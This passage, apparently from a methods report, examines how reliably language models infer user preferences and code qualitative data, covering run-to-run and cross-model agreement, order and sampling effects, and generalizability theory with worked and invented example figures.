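Chat applications may add stored memories or search results to the prompt, so the model's input can differ each time the same question is asked. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared repeated answers to benchmark questions. On WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous words refer to, GPT-5.4 Thinking had a test–retest agreement of 95.9% through the programming interface and 77.5% through the chat interface. Claude Haiku's agreement differed little between the two interfaces.

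Exact repetition is possible for people who control the hardware. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes one method that makes the calculation independent of the batch and another that checks and corrects it afterwards. Both slow it down somewhat. Exact repetition would help an auditor prove where a list came from, but it only replays one draw, so it doesn't show what other draws would have produced. A cache that returns a stored answer can also make results look more reliable than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers account for caching and repeat their tests even at temperature zero.

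### Eight models and 668 interviews

The November 2026 audit by Tamme and colleagues compares repeated runs with different models on a large scale. It uses interviews that an AI interviewer held within one organisation. The interviews covered six themes, such as AI training and employee engagement, rather than preferences.

For each of six themes, eight models from five vendors wrote one codebook apiece from the same 15 interviews on that theme, for a total of 48 codebooks. Each model then coded all 13,166 passages from the 668 interviews three times with its own codebooks and three times with a shared set written by Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Opus coded the passages only three times because its own codebooks were the shared set. This gave 15 combinations of model and codebook per theme, and 6 × 15 × 3 = 270 coding runs.

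| Model | Codes per codebook | Passages coded (own codebook) | Alpha between runs, own codebook | Alpha between runs, shared codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
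| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

When different models applied the shared codebook, alpha between them was only 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the theme. Even DeepSeek, the least consistent model, agreed more across its own runs than the models agreed with each other. On the shared codebook, disagreement between models averaged about 31% of the level expected by chance, roughly double the 16% between runs of the same model.

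Models were no more consistent with the codebooks they had written than with the shared codebook, which Opus wrote. Five of the seven models other than Opus were slightly more consistent with the shared one. Agreement was only slightly higher among the four Anthropic models (alpha of about 0.71) than among the other four (0.68), and the Anthropic models may have benefited from a codebook that an Anthropic model wrote.

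The workload codes described earlier show that the choice of model affects which questions an analyst can answer. A manager who wanted to know whether staff lacked time to recover could count that directly with Opus's code for protected time and recovery, but not with any of GPT-4.1's three codes. GPT-4.1's code for fragmentation and task switching would be better for finding out whether constant task switching was the problem. Both models could apply their codes with an alpha above 0.8, so a manager using either set would see no sign that something was missing.

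Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so the first column of the table cannot separate differences between models from differences between runs of the same model. The averages cover six themes, so the difference between 15 and 25 codes is probably more than luck. But GPT-4.1 might have separated working hours from stress on a second attempt. The lack of repeated codebooks is a serious gap for someone who infers preferences, because Run A and Run B differ in the codebook-writing step.

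The comparison between models also has weaknesses. Most models received 60 passages per prompt, but Gemini received 30 and DeepSeek 20 because their answers tended to break off. These two had the lowest alphas on their own codebooks, and it is unclear whether the models or the settings were responsible. The figures for agreement between models use only one run per model. The files also named the codebook's author, which may have influenced the models that applied it.

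### Freer tasks and less agreement

A model's consistency across runs seems to depend heavily on how much freedom the task leaves. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models label 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative, a task that leaves very little freedom. Each model gave between 90% and 98% of the articles the same label in all five runs.

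*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* gave models the harder task of sorting 150 transcripts by main need into nine categories, including one for answers that express no need. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts in the voice of refugees, and some mention competing needs. The study ran 46 configurations of 20 models seven times each and compared each configuration's most frequent answer for each transcript with the verdict of human experts. Alpha with the experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.92 and was at least 0.80 for 32 configurations.

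The 32 reliable configurations evidently gave nearly every transcript the same code in all seven runs. According to the paper there were no exceptions, but it also reports error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. One transcript makes up 0.7% of the total, so rates that low can only come from individual runs that deviated. Mistral Large 3, by contrast, gave two or three different codes to a third of the transcripts.

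Reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's alpha with the experts from 0.61 to 0.82. Two researchers could therefore both report using Haiku 4.5 and get clearly different results because only one had switched reasoning on.

Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026) asked three models to sort 116 quotes from online forums for software engineers and project managers into seven kinds of behaviour related to psychological safety, such as admitting mistakes. They ran each model ten times with each of two prompts, always at temperature zero. With the prompt that contained no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa with the human coders ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 across runs, so a researcher who ran it once could have reported either figure. The kappas for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek varied about half as much.

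The study measures stability by the spread of these kappas. This may hide much of the variation, because two runs can match the human labels equally often but on different quotes. Comparing the runs' labels directly would be more informative.

The same study also shows that models can agree with each other because they make the same mistake. The human coders assigned "sharing negative feedback" to four quotes. Without examples, two of the models assigned it to 19 and the third to 21. Wherever the models made this mistake on the same quotes, it would raise a coefficient of agreement between them.

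### A ranking that did not survive its own audit

Sarkar studied a more open-ended task, in which a model reads the instructions written for another AI system and lists the rules and conditions they contain. Eight models each read between 3 and 22 sets of instructions, two to five times. The average Jaccard similarity between the lists ranged from 0.39 for gpt-oss:120b to 0.96 for minimax-m2.1, which seemed to rank the models clearly by reproducibility.

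Sarkar then tested the ranking by drawing new samples from the same instructions and ranking the models again each time. The last-place model stayed last in 99% of the samples, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. But the top two each kept their place in only 68%, and the middle four kept theirs in 27% to 48%. The model ranked first had completed just three sets of instructions, while the runner-up had completed 22.

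The ranking also depended on which round of testing supplied the results for models that had read the same instructions in more than one round. An analyst could reasonably prefer the round with the larger time budget or the earliest round. The choice changed the scores of four of the eight models and moved the share of cases with perfectly repeated lists from 28% to 21%. It is safe to conclude that some models reproduce their own lists much less consistently than others, but not that one of them is the best.

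Most items in these instructions had a marker and a name that the models only had to copy. In a second experiment, 11 models read 19 files without markers and had to decide what counted as a separate item. Average similarity between runs of the same model fell to 0.22, and in 15% of cases two or more runs had no item in common. The two experiments also differed in their texts and most of their models, so the missing markers may not explain the whole drop.

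This second task is closer to creating preference statements than anything in the audit by Tamme and colleagues. The score is low partly because two items counted as the same only if their names matched exactly. Ignoring differences in prefixes and punctuation raised it only to 0.25, but synonyms still counted as different items, as "short" and "brief" would in a list of preferences. The runs also usually divided the text differently, since two lists had the same number of items in only 20% of comparisons.

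### Preferences without a person

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, October 2026) studies the preferences of imaginary people. The researchers described an imaginary traveller by age, education and departure airport, and asked a model how likely this traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. They used nine models with downloadable weights and also asked about restaurants and household products.

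Each model was fairly consistent across repeated runs. When Llama 70B answered twice, the two lists of its five most likely destinations had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.72, and about half of the pairs were identical. The average similarity between Llama 70B's lists and those of the larger Llama 405B was only 0.12, and the two models gave the same most likely destination for 30% of the imaginary travellers. The main findings also held at temperature zero, so random draws don't explain the difference between the models.

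Huang and colleagues found much lower agreement between models (0.12) than within one (0.72). They describe the difference as an order of magnitude, which overstates it somewhat, because they use a within-model figure of 1.0. That figure comes from pooled answers after the top five had stopped changing, so it is 1.0 by definition, and 0.72 is the fairer figure to compare with 0.12.

These results don't carry over directly to inferred preferences, because the prompts included no choices for the models to explain. When a prompt describes a traveller only by age, education and home airport, the model has to fill in the rest from its training, and models with different training fill it in differently. A record of a user's choices restricts what a model can plausibly write, to a degree that depends on the record's length.

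As a simplified example of the effect, suppose a user either likes short replies and picks the shorter one 80% of the time, or doesn't care about length and picks it half the time. Before seeing any evidence, one model assigns an 80% probability to the user liking short replies, and another assigns 30%. The user then picks the shorter reply in four out of every five comparisons.

| Comparisons seen | First model's probability that the user likes short replies | Second model's probability |
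|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% |
| 10 | 96% | 75% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% |

After 10 comparisons, the first model would confidently write "prefers short replies", while the second might leave it out. After 20, both would include it. Language models don't follow this formula exactly, but disagreement like that in the airport study should be most likely for users who have made few choices.

In another task, the model receives a finished description of a person and predicts what that person would choose. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the answers depend on how the question is asked and on the model. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang et al., 2025), however, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned broadly similar dollar values to bundles of goods when given the same descriptions of people. Models may have to guess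 less from a detailed description than from just an age and a level of education.

### Repeated inference about the same person

Few experiments have repeatedly inferred one person's preferences from their behaviour and measured how well the results agree. Findeis and colleagues published six runs per user for Inverse Constitutional AI, but for only two people. Movva and colleagues repeated WIMHF on a whole dataset instead of on individuals. No published study seems to have had several models each write free-form statements of the same real users' preferences several times and reported the agreement.

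The closest study is *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used the conversations of ten people who had talked to an AI companion for 36 to 120 days. Three AI agents, running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each person's whole history and filled in a form about how that person thinks, feels and decides. Each agent did this three times per person. Agreement, measured by the overlap between two completed forms, was 0.93 to 0.95 between runs of the same agent and 0.86 to 0.88 between different agents.

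These figures are high, and they come from real people and recent models. But the form supplied the categories in advance, so the agents never had to decide whether brevity and lack of filler were one trait or two. For some kinds of field, the score also depends only on whether the agent filled in the field, so two forms could match even if they described different traits of the same kind. The results suggest that a fixed list of questions makes inferences about people repeatable, but they don't show that free statements such as those from Run A and Run B would be equally stable.

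The agents also agreed with each other much more than with each person's reference form, where agreement was only 0.69 to 0.70. They tended to fill in fields that the reference leaves empty. Behnam and colleagues conclude that the agents inferred more about people than those people had revealed. The reference is imperfect, since a model produced it before people reviewed it. Even so, agents from three companies evidently share some tendencies in how they infer preferences, and measuring agreement between them can't detect those tendencies.

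There is better evidence about the step after inference, applying a preference to actual choices. Clifford and colleagues measured agreement on which reply a principle favours (80.5% within one model and 72.2% between models, as given earlier) and on whether a principle applies at all (87.0% within a model and 82.8% between models).

### Why models disagree more with each other than with themselves

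Part of the disagreement between two models is only the inconsistency that each shows alone. Suppose one model says that a comparison supports "prefers short replies" in a share p of its runs, and another does so in a share q. The chance that a run of the first disagrees with a run of the second is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

Half of the expression in square brackets is the average rate at which the models disagree with themselves. The last term is the extra disagreement due to the difference between the models. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the models disagree with themselves 25% of the time on average and with each other 74% of the time, so the difference between them accounts for 49 percentage points.

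The same subtraction gives a rough estimate for real data. In the experiment by Clifford and colleagues, runs of one model disagreed about the favoured reply in 19.5% of cases, and different models disagreed in 27.8%. About 70% of the disagreement between models would therefore occur even if the models did not differ. In the interview audit, the share was about half. Using one model instead of several would remove less of the disagreement than the figures for different models suggest.

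At least three things could explain the remainder. Models may interpret a code differently, divide the material more or less finely, or need different amounts of evidence before assigning a code.

Granularity matters most when models create their own lists. If one model writes 15 codes and another writes 25, and each code can match only one other, the models share only 60% of the distinct codes even when every code on the shorter list has a match. Models' lists can also diverge as they process more material. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a simulated user and let them update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. Four of the models started with about 16 to 19 inferred attributes and ended with between 103 and 125. The pilot had only two simulated users, and the models were instructed to keep what they had already written, so the totals are probably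 higher than they would be in practice. Granularity can't explain the gap on the shared codebook, though, because all eight models had the same codes there.

Different thresholds are a plausible cause of disagreement because models can rank cases alike but differ on which ones qualify for a label. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated 12 descriptions of people. All ranked the attractive profiles above the mixed ones and the mixed ones above the unattractive ones, but their average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09. Counting every rating above 4.5 as a "yes" could have produced quite different labels from models with the same ranking.

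An analyst can tell a difference in threshold from a difference in reading by looking at which model says yes alone. The following counts are invented:

| Cause of disagreement | Both say yes | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Different readings | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Raw agreement is 80% and alpha is 0.59 in both rows, so neither figure shows whether the models differ in their threshold or in how they read the code. In the first row, the more lenient model accepts every case that the stricter one accepts, as would happen if one model required a quarter fewer words and the other only a tenth. In the second row, each model accepts cases that the other rejects. The draft code "more concise" produced this pattern earlier, when one run counted words and the other looked for filler. Random variation obscures these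 patterns, so the analyst needs far more than ten comparisons. A numerical rule may fix a difference in threshold, but a difference in reading usually requires splitting or rewriting the code.

For preferences, the available evidence suggests that models disagree more because they interpret principles differently than because they have different thresholds for applying them. In the data from Clifford and colleagues, changing the model lowered agreement on whether a principle applied, where thresholds should matter most, by about four points. It lowered agreement on which reply the principle favoured by about eight points, even though both models had already accepted that the principle applied. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many of the principles apply to almost no comparisons. Models can easily agree that those principles don't apply, which could hide differences in threshold.

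The reason for the gap matters when a provider retires a model. A stored sentence such as "prefers short replies" stays the same, but the new model may apply it to different replies. Anyone who kept the old model's labels can have the new model code the same comparisons and see what changed. If the new model only assigns the code more often, an explicit threshold may be enough. If it also drops cases that the old model accepted, the sentence probably needs rewriting before the assistant uses it again.

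## The order of the samples and the separation of sources of disagreement

Disagreement between runs and models is easiest to interpret when every run reads the same evidence in the same order. That isn't always so in practice. One analyst may sort a user's choices by date and another by topic, and an assistant sees them in whatever order the user made them. Three effects can then change the inferred preferences:

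- Position: the model reads all ten comparisons in one prompt, and a comparison's influence depends on where it stands.
- Path: the model reads the comparisons one at a time and revises its description after each, so early inferences affect later ones.
- Selection: the model reads only some of the comparisons, and others would have supported different preferences.

Inverse Constitutional AI avoids position and path effects when it writes its rules. But CIPHER and PROSE depend on the path, and WIMHF's feature names depend on selection.

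### Position within one prompt

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence even if the order of its parts means nothing. *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's internal representation of each token depends on the token's position and on the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the first comparison without information from the other nine, and the last one with information from all of them.

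Some experiments have found that evidence has more influence when it appears early. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items and kept the neutral filler around it unchanged. In four model configurations, the evidence changed the model's stated belief more when it came first. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (2024) reports a similar effect for items near the start of the prompt when a model personalises its output using a user's earlier texts.

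Late evidence can also count for more. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both tendencies with a single number, a. If S is how strongly the model favours a conclusion and Δ is the push that a new piece of evidence would give on its own, a simplified version of the account is

S_new = (1 + a)S + Δ

Suppose S starts at 0, one choice supports "prefers short replies" (Δ = 1) and another contradicts it (Δ = −1). If a is 0, S returns to 0 in either order. If a is −0.2, S ends at −0.2 when the supporting choice comes first and at 0.2 when it comes last, so the later choice has more influence. If a is 0.2, the earlier choice has more influence. In the study's arithmetic task, a was negative for every model.

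*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes classic work by the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn in which people showed both tendencies too. An analyst therefore can't correct for position with a general rule and has to measure its effect for each model and task.

### Reversing the codebook

The order of the codes in a codebook also affects how models apply them. The best evidence comes from political event coding, which turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters assign one of 15 labels to the action of one named actor towards another. The labels distinguish between closely related actions. Announcing a hunger strike against the security forces is labelled "threaten", carrying it out is labelled "protest", and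 ending it after negotiations is labelled "yield".

The researchers wrote one codebook with short definitions and a fuller one with examples, boundary notes and rules for commonly confused labels. They reversed the order of the entries but did not change the definitions, and ran both orders on 312 examples. Reversing the order changed 25.5% of the predictions with the short definitions and 21.2% with the fuller ones. Random variation probably doesn't explain these changes, because the models always output the most likely token.

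About a fifth of the individual records changed with the fuller codebook, but accuracy barely moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%. The changes from right to wrong, at most 10.3% of the predictions, must have nearly offset those from wrong to right, at most 10.9%. Any other changes replaced one wrong label with another. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have concluded that order was harmless.

Fuller definitions helped somewhat, raising Fleiss' kappa across the original, reversed and shuffled codebooks from 0.743 to 0.782. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, since reversing the codebook still changed 25.6% of predictions. Reversing the list of permitted labels changed 35.4% of predictions when the models were given worked examples but no definitions.

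These results from He and colleagues come from small models coding news reports, and they concern the order of the codes rather than the order of a user's choices. They are also reported without intervals. They are still a good reason to test a preference codebook with its codes in more than one order before trusting its labels.

Newer models can also be sensitive to the order of answer options. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested models that pick from a list without writing any text. GPT-6 Luna gave identical answers to repeated requests, so a test of repeated runs would have shown perfect agreement. Yet shuffling the options changed an average of 13.2% of its answers across five sets of questions. None of the questions was about inferred preferences.

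The effect grew with the length of the list. Shuffling the options changed 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers about bank customers' requests when there were two options and 17.0% when there were 20. The model also changed more answers when it was uncertain. With 20 options, shuffling only those it had practically ruled out changed 15.3% of its answers, about as many as shuffling its top three choices (14.0%). An analyst who adds 15 rare codes to a codebook may therefore alter how a model applies the code "prefers short replies", even to comparisons where none of the new codes fits.

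In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested preferences more directly by asking models which of two answers a human judge would prefer. Shuffling the answers lowered GPT-4o mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.51. When the prompt included worked examples, shuffling lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.48. Both results come from an old model, but they show that adding examples does not reliably reduce the effect of order.

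### How an early choice can fix the hypothesis

Suppose a model reads the ten comparisons from the codebook example one at a time and revises a single statement about length. The user chose the clearly shorter reply in comparisons 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the clearly longer one in comparisons 4, 8, 9 and 10. In the other two, the replies show no clear difference in length. The statements below are invented, but each is a reasonable edit of the one above it.

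| Comparisons read | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | prefers short replies | prefers detailed replies |
| Seven | prefers short replies, but not heavily padded ones | prefers detailed replies, but accepts short, friendly ones |
| Ten | prefers short replies, but not heavily padded ones, and wants detail on hard questions | prefers detailed replies, but accepts short ones if they are friendly or the question is easy |

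In each order, the first three choices agree and determine the main clause of the description. Later choices only add exceptions, even though the full set of choices is evenly split. An assistant given the first description would answer an ordinary question briefly, while one given the second would answer at length.

Some prompts encourage this. *PREDICT* (2024), which infers preferences from which coloured shapes a user picks up, prompts the model to make the fewest changes to the existing list that would improve its imitation of the user. This prevents needless rewriting, but adding "on hard questions" to a preference for short replies is always a smaller change than dropping the preference.

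Models also tend to hold on to a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models often identified a new fact as weakening a conclusion but still endorsed the conclusion in the same answer. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B. The test used logic problems, so the size of the bias may differ when models infer preferences.

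Some methods avoid path dependence. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave the same observations in different orders to a language model and to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model. The Gaussian process always reached the same final state, while the language model could end in different ones. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, also avoids path dependence by storing only running sums of the evidence, which don't depend on the order it arrives in. A tally of the user's choices likewise comes to four short and four long whichever comparison comes first.

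### Tests on a user's memory

*RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test to reordering a preference summary. The researchers built an assistant's memory of a user twice from the same records, once in the original order and once in reverse, without changing their text or dates. A model then answered questions about the user from each memory. Because answers vary even between runs with the same memory, the researchers subtracted that disagreement from the disagreement between runs with different memories.

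One memory grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. Reversing the order of the records added 53 percentage points of disagreement. In one case, the memory built in the original order kept a record about a user's later financial activities and lost the only one about the pleasure of making a budget with friends, which was the subject of the question. This memory was deliberately crude, so little can be inferred from its losses about a system that summarises.

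A second memory wrote summaries. Reversing the records changed its text for all 63 questions but added only 5.9 points of disagreement, with an interval from 1.6 to 11.2. Reversing only the order of the finished summaries in the prompt, which isolates the effect of reading order, added 1.3 points, with an interval that included zero. For this memory, both effects were small, but the order in which the model built the summaries mattered more than the order in which it later read them.

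This is mildly reassuring for preference descriptions, because a description's wording could change without changing what an assistant does. However, each user had only four to seven records, and the questions tested recall of facts. No published study seems to have reordered one person's choices and compared the resulting free-form preference statements.

### Which samples the model reads

Which comparisons are sampled can change the result even if their order has no effect. If an analyst draws five of the ten comparisons at random, the user picks the clearly shorter reply more often than the clearly longer one in 36% of possible draws. The opposite is true in another 36%, and the rest are ties. Two runs could therefore produce opposite descriptions of the user's preference, each accurate for its own sample.

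In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how much accuracy depends on the choice of worked examples in a prompt and on their order. They drew ten sets of examples for each task, arranged each set in ten orders and measured accuracy on the same test questions. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.25 percentage points between sets and 1.97 between orders, so accuracy varied only 14% more when the examples were replaced than when they were rearranged. On tasks with open-ended answers, it varied 46% more.

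The comparison probably understates how much the selection of samples matters when inferring preferences. One good set of worked examples can replace another because the examples teach a model how to do a task, whereas a user's choices are the evidence for the description. Leaving out the only choice about medicines removes a condition that reordering the remaining choices cannot restore.

The interview audit by Tamme and colleagues can't fill this gap, because every model read the same interviews.

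### When the real order matters

When preferences change, the order of the samples helps show which preference is current. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), the source of the short histories that Xu and colleagues used, includes a user who loves Italian food and later prefers Mediterranean cuisine. An assistant that ignored the order would have no reason to favour the newer statement. *When Context Changes* (2026) proves more generally that if something has had m values in random order, a reader who ignores the order will pick the latest value with probability 1/m. With two conflicting preferences, that probability is 1/2.

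Xu and colleagues reversed the order of import for longer histories of 38 to 62 sessions. Their memory system kept the last eight sessions imported, so the reversal made it keep the oldest ones. Accuracy fell by 39 percentage points on questions about updated facts and by 20 points on questions about preferences.

Recommendation systems built on language models seem to make little use of the order of a user's history. *Enhancing Temporal Sensitivity of Large Language Model for Recommendation with Counterfactual Tuning* (2025) cites earlier work in which shuffling that history lowered their performance less than that of traditional systems. *Lost in Sequence* (2025) uses the same test and finds that two language-model systems fail to capture the sequence.

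Language models can still be sensitive to order in ways that don't help. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) shuffled the purchase histories of people who bought video games. The language model's average score for ranking the next purchase hardly changed (0.596, against 0.598 in the original order), but its scores had a standard deviation of 0.085 across shuffles, compared with 0.030 and 0.017 for two conventional systems. Part of that gap reflects the language model's higher average. As a share of the average, the standard deviation was about 14%, against 10% and 7%. Chronological order did not reliably give the best results, which suggests that much of the sensitivity had nothing to do with changing tastes.

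A simple precaution is to write the date into every comparison and keep it there when shuffling. The model can then still recognise which preferences are recent, so any change in its answer after shuffling is an artefact of the order.

### Measuring the effect of order

A study that shuffles the samples before each run can't say how much of the disagreement comes from the shuffling. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in up to 100 runs per condition while models selected survey variables. That shows how stable the whole procedure is, but it mixes order effects with ordinary run-to-run variation. A design that separates them needs a few more steps:

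1. Divide each person's dated comparisons at random into two halves of equal size.
2. Arrange each half in several random orders, say five.
3. Run the model at least three times in every order. As *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, a design with a single run can't estimate its own noise.
4. Fix the matching rule or the code in advance and calculate disagreement between pairs of runs.
5. Resample people, not runs, to get intervals.

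The result might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Pairs of runs | Disagreement about "prefers short replies" |
|---|---|
| Same half, same order | 12% |
| Same half, different orders | 20% |
| Different halves | 29% |

Changing the order of the samples adds 8 percentage points to the baseline disagreement of 12%, and changing which samples are selected adds another 9. As with two models, subtracting disagreement rates separates these sources for a yes-or-no code, but for whole lists of statements the differences are only descriptive.

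The halves must not overlap, because shared comparisons would make their results agree more. The two rows that test a single half must also use halves rather than the full record, because a model with less evidence will usually be less consistent. The analyst can separate the effects of position and path by running the whole procedure twice, once with all comparisons in one prompt and once with an update after each comparison.

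Testing several random orders is better than testing one reversal, because a reversal is only one of the 3,628,800 ways to arrange ten comparisons. Xu and colleagues used histories short enough to try every order, and found that about 80% of the orders changed which records the crude memory kept.

### Remedies and what they cost

Sorting the samples by a fixed rule, such as oldest first, takes almost no effort. When Xu and colleagues made the crude memory follow the original order of the records, its contents no longer depended on the order of arrival. But a fixed order only makes the result repeatable. Every run then has whatever bias that order introduces, and an analyst who sorted the samples by topic might get a different result.

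Averaging over several orders deals with the bias more directly. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) averaged a model's predictions over 16 orders of the worked examples, which took sixteen times the computation. This slightly improved the model's probabilities, but accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference well within chance. The choice of orders also matters. Huang and colleagues averaged over rotations, in which each option takes every position once, and shuffling still changed 6.6% of GPT-6 Luna's answers. Preference statements can't be averaged because they are sentences, so the analyst would have to keep those that appear in most orders, which brings back the problem of matching.

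Judging each item alone prevents the order of the items from affecting the result. Huang and colleagues' method scores every option separately, then compares the best few in all rotations of a ranking that doesn't depend on the original order. With this method, shuffling the options changed none of GPT-6 Luna's answers, and average accuracy was almost the same as with rotations of the full list. A preference codebook could have the model apply one code per prompt, which would take 20 prompts for 20 codes. Judging each comparison alone also avoids order effects and works for a code like "prefers short replies", but it can't reveal "likes variety", which exists only across choices.

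Rereading the full record at every update removes path dependence but not position effects. For 100 comparisons, this means 5,050 readings (1 + 2 + … + 100) instead of 100. Updating after every tenth comparison reduces the total to 550.

Training can also reduce order sensitivity, but it may teach a model to be consistently wrong. Chu and colleagues trained small models on reordered copies of each example. Llama-3.2-3B's consistency across orders rose by 5.3 points on a search task, but its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. On mathematics problems, consistency rose by 2.1 points and accuracy fell by 8.4. They propose reinforcement learning that rewards answers for being both correct and stable, and report gains in both accuracy and consistency. Applying this reward to inferred preferences would require a standard of correctness, perhaps the user's later choices.

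### Generalizability theory

An analyst with a limited budget has to choose between more runs, more sample orders and more models. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores, guides this choice by dividing the variance of a score among its sources. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to ratings by language models, and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses it to plan audits of the brands that models recommend.

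Suppose several models rate how strongly each person prefers short replies, using the same comparisons in several orders, with repeated runs. The design is crossed if every model rates every person in every order. Each rating is then a sum of parts:

rating = overall mean + person + model + order + person × model + person × order + model × order + residual

The person part is what the analyst wants to know. The model part covers some models rating everybody higher than others do, and the person × model part covers models disagreeing about which people like brevity more. The order parts work the same way. The residual is the variation that remains between runs of the same model with the samples in the same order.

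If the aim is to rank people by the strength of the preference, anything that shifts everybody equally does no harm. The generalizability coefficient, which like alpha has a maximum of 1, therefore leaves those parts out:

G = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pm/n_m + σ²_po/n_o + σ²_e/(n_m n_o n_r))

The σ² terms are the variances for people, person × model, person × order and the residual. The numbers of models, orders and runs per combination are n_m, n_o and n_r. Averaging over three models divides the person × model variance by three, but extra runs of a single model do not reduce it.

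Take invented variances of 0.50 for people, 0.20 for person × model, 0.10 for person × order and 0.20 for the residual:

| Models | Orders | Runs of each combination | Ratings per person | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.82 |

Ten runs of one model in one order raise G only from 0.50 to 0.61, and no number of runs could raise it above 0.625 (0.50/0.80). Twelve ratings spread over three models and two orders raise it to 0.79. Once the analyst knows the variances, using more orders and running each combination of model and order once is better still.

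The same variances show that agreement between runs can overstate reliability. Two runs of one model in one order share the person variance and both person interactions, so their ratings would correlate at (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10)/1.00 = 0.80. If a study reported only this correlation, its measure would seem reliable, although a single rating has a G of 0.50.

Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 language learners' emails, varying the wording of the prompt instead of the order of the samples. Alpha between runs of the same model and prompt was 0.91 to 0.94, but G for a single rating was 0.74. Using five runs raised G to 0.78, while using four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88.

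### What the formula assumes

The formula treats ratings as numbers with equal steps, so moving from "none" to "mild" counts as much as moving from "mild" to "strong". It also treats the parts as uncorrelated. For a yes-or-no code or a three-level scale, it is at best a planning aid, and Kishore recommends checking the result with a model made for ordered categories.

It assumes that there is no three-way interaction, meaning that no order has an effect specific to one model and one person. Suppose half of the invented residual, 0.10, were such an interaction. Repeated runs wouldn't reduce it, and G for ten runs of one model in one order would be 0.55 instead of 0.61. An analyst can detect this interaction only by repeating runs within each combination of person, model and order. With a single run, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes, the highest-order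 interaction can't be separated from error. Kishore's simulation includes the three-way term, which had a variance of 0.072, compared with 0.108 for the residual.

Orders are crossed with people only if they follow a rule that applies to everyone, such as oldest sample first. If the analyst draws random orders separately for each person, the person × order variance also includes any general effect of order. This is acceptable as long as the analyst reports it.

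The formula treats the models as representatives of a larger set that the analyst would accept as substitutes. If the assistant will only use the same three models, their average judgement is the thing to measure, and the person × model variance counts as signal instead of error. G for three models, two orders and two runs then rises from 0.79 to 0.89. But the higher figure applies only to these three models' judgements of people, and it no longer holds once a provider retires one of them.

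Sometimes the score itself matters, not only the ranking. If an assistant writes briefly for everyone who scores above 3, a model that rates everybody half a point higher will change who gets brief answers. The analyst then needs the dependability coefficient, which also counts the variances for model, order and model × order as error. With an extra variance of 0.10 between models, a single rating would have a dependability of 0.45 instead of 0.50. In Kishore's simulation, the dependability of a single rating was 0.67, while the coefficient for rankings was 0.74.

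Analysts usually estimate the variances with a mixed-effects model. In a balanced design they can also do it by hand from an analysis of variance. If there is no three-way interaction, for example,

σ²_pm = (MS_pm − MS_e)/(n_o n_r)

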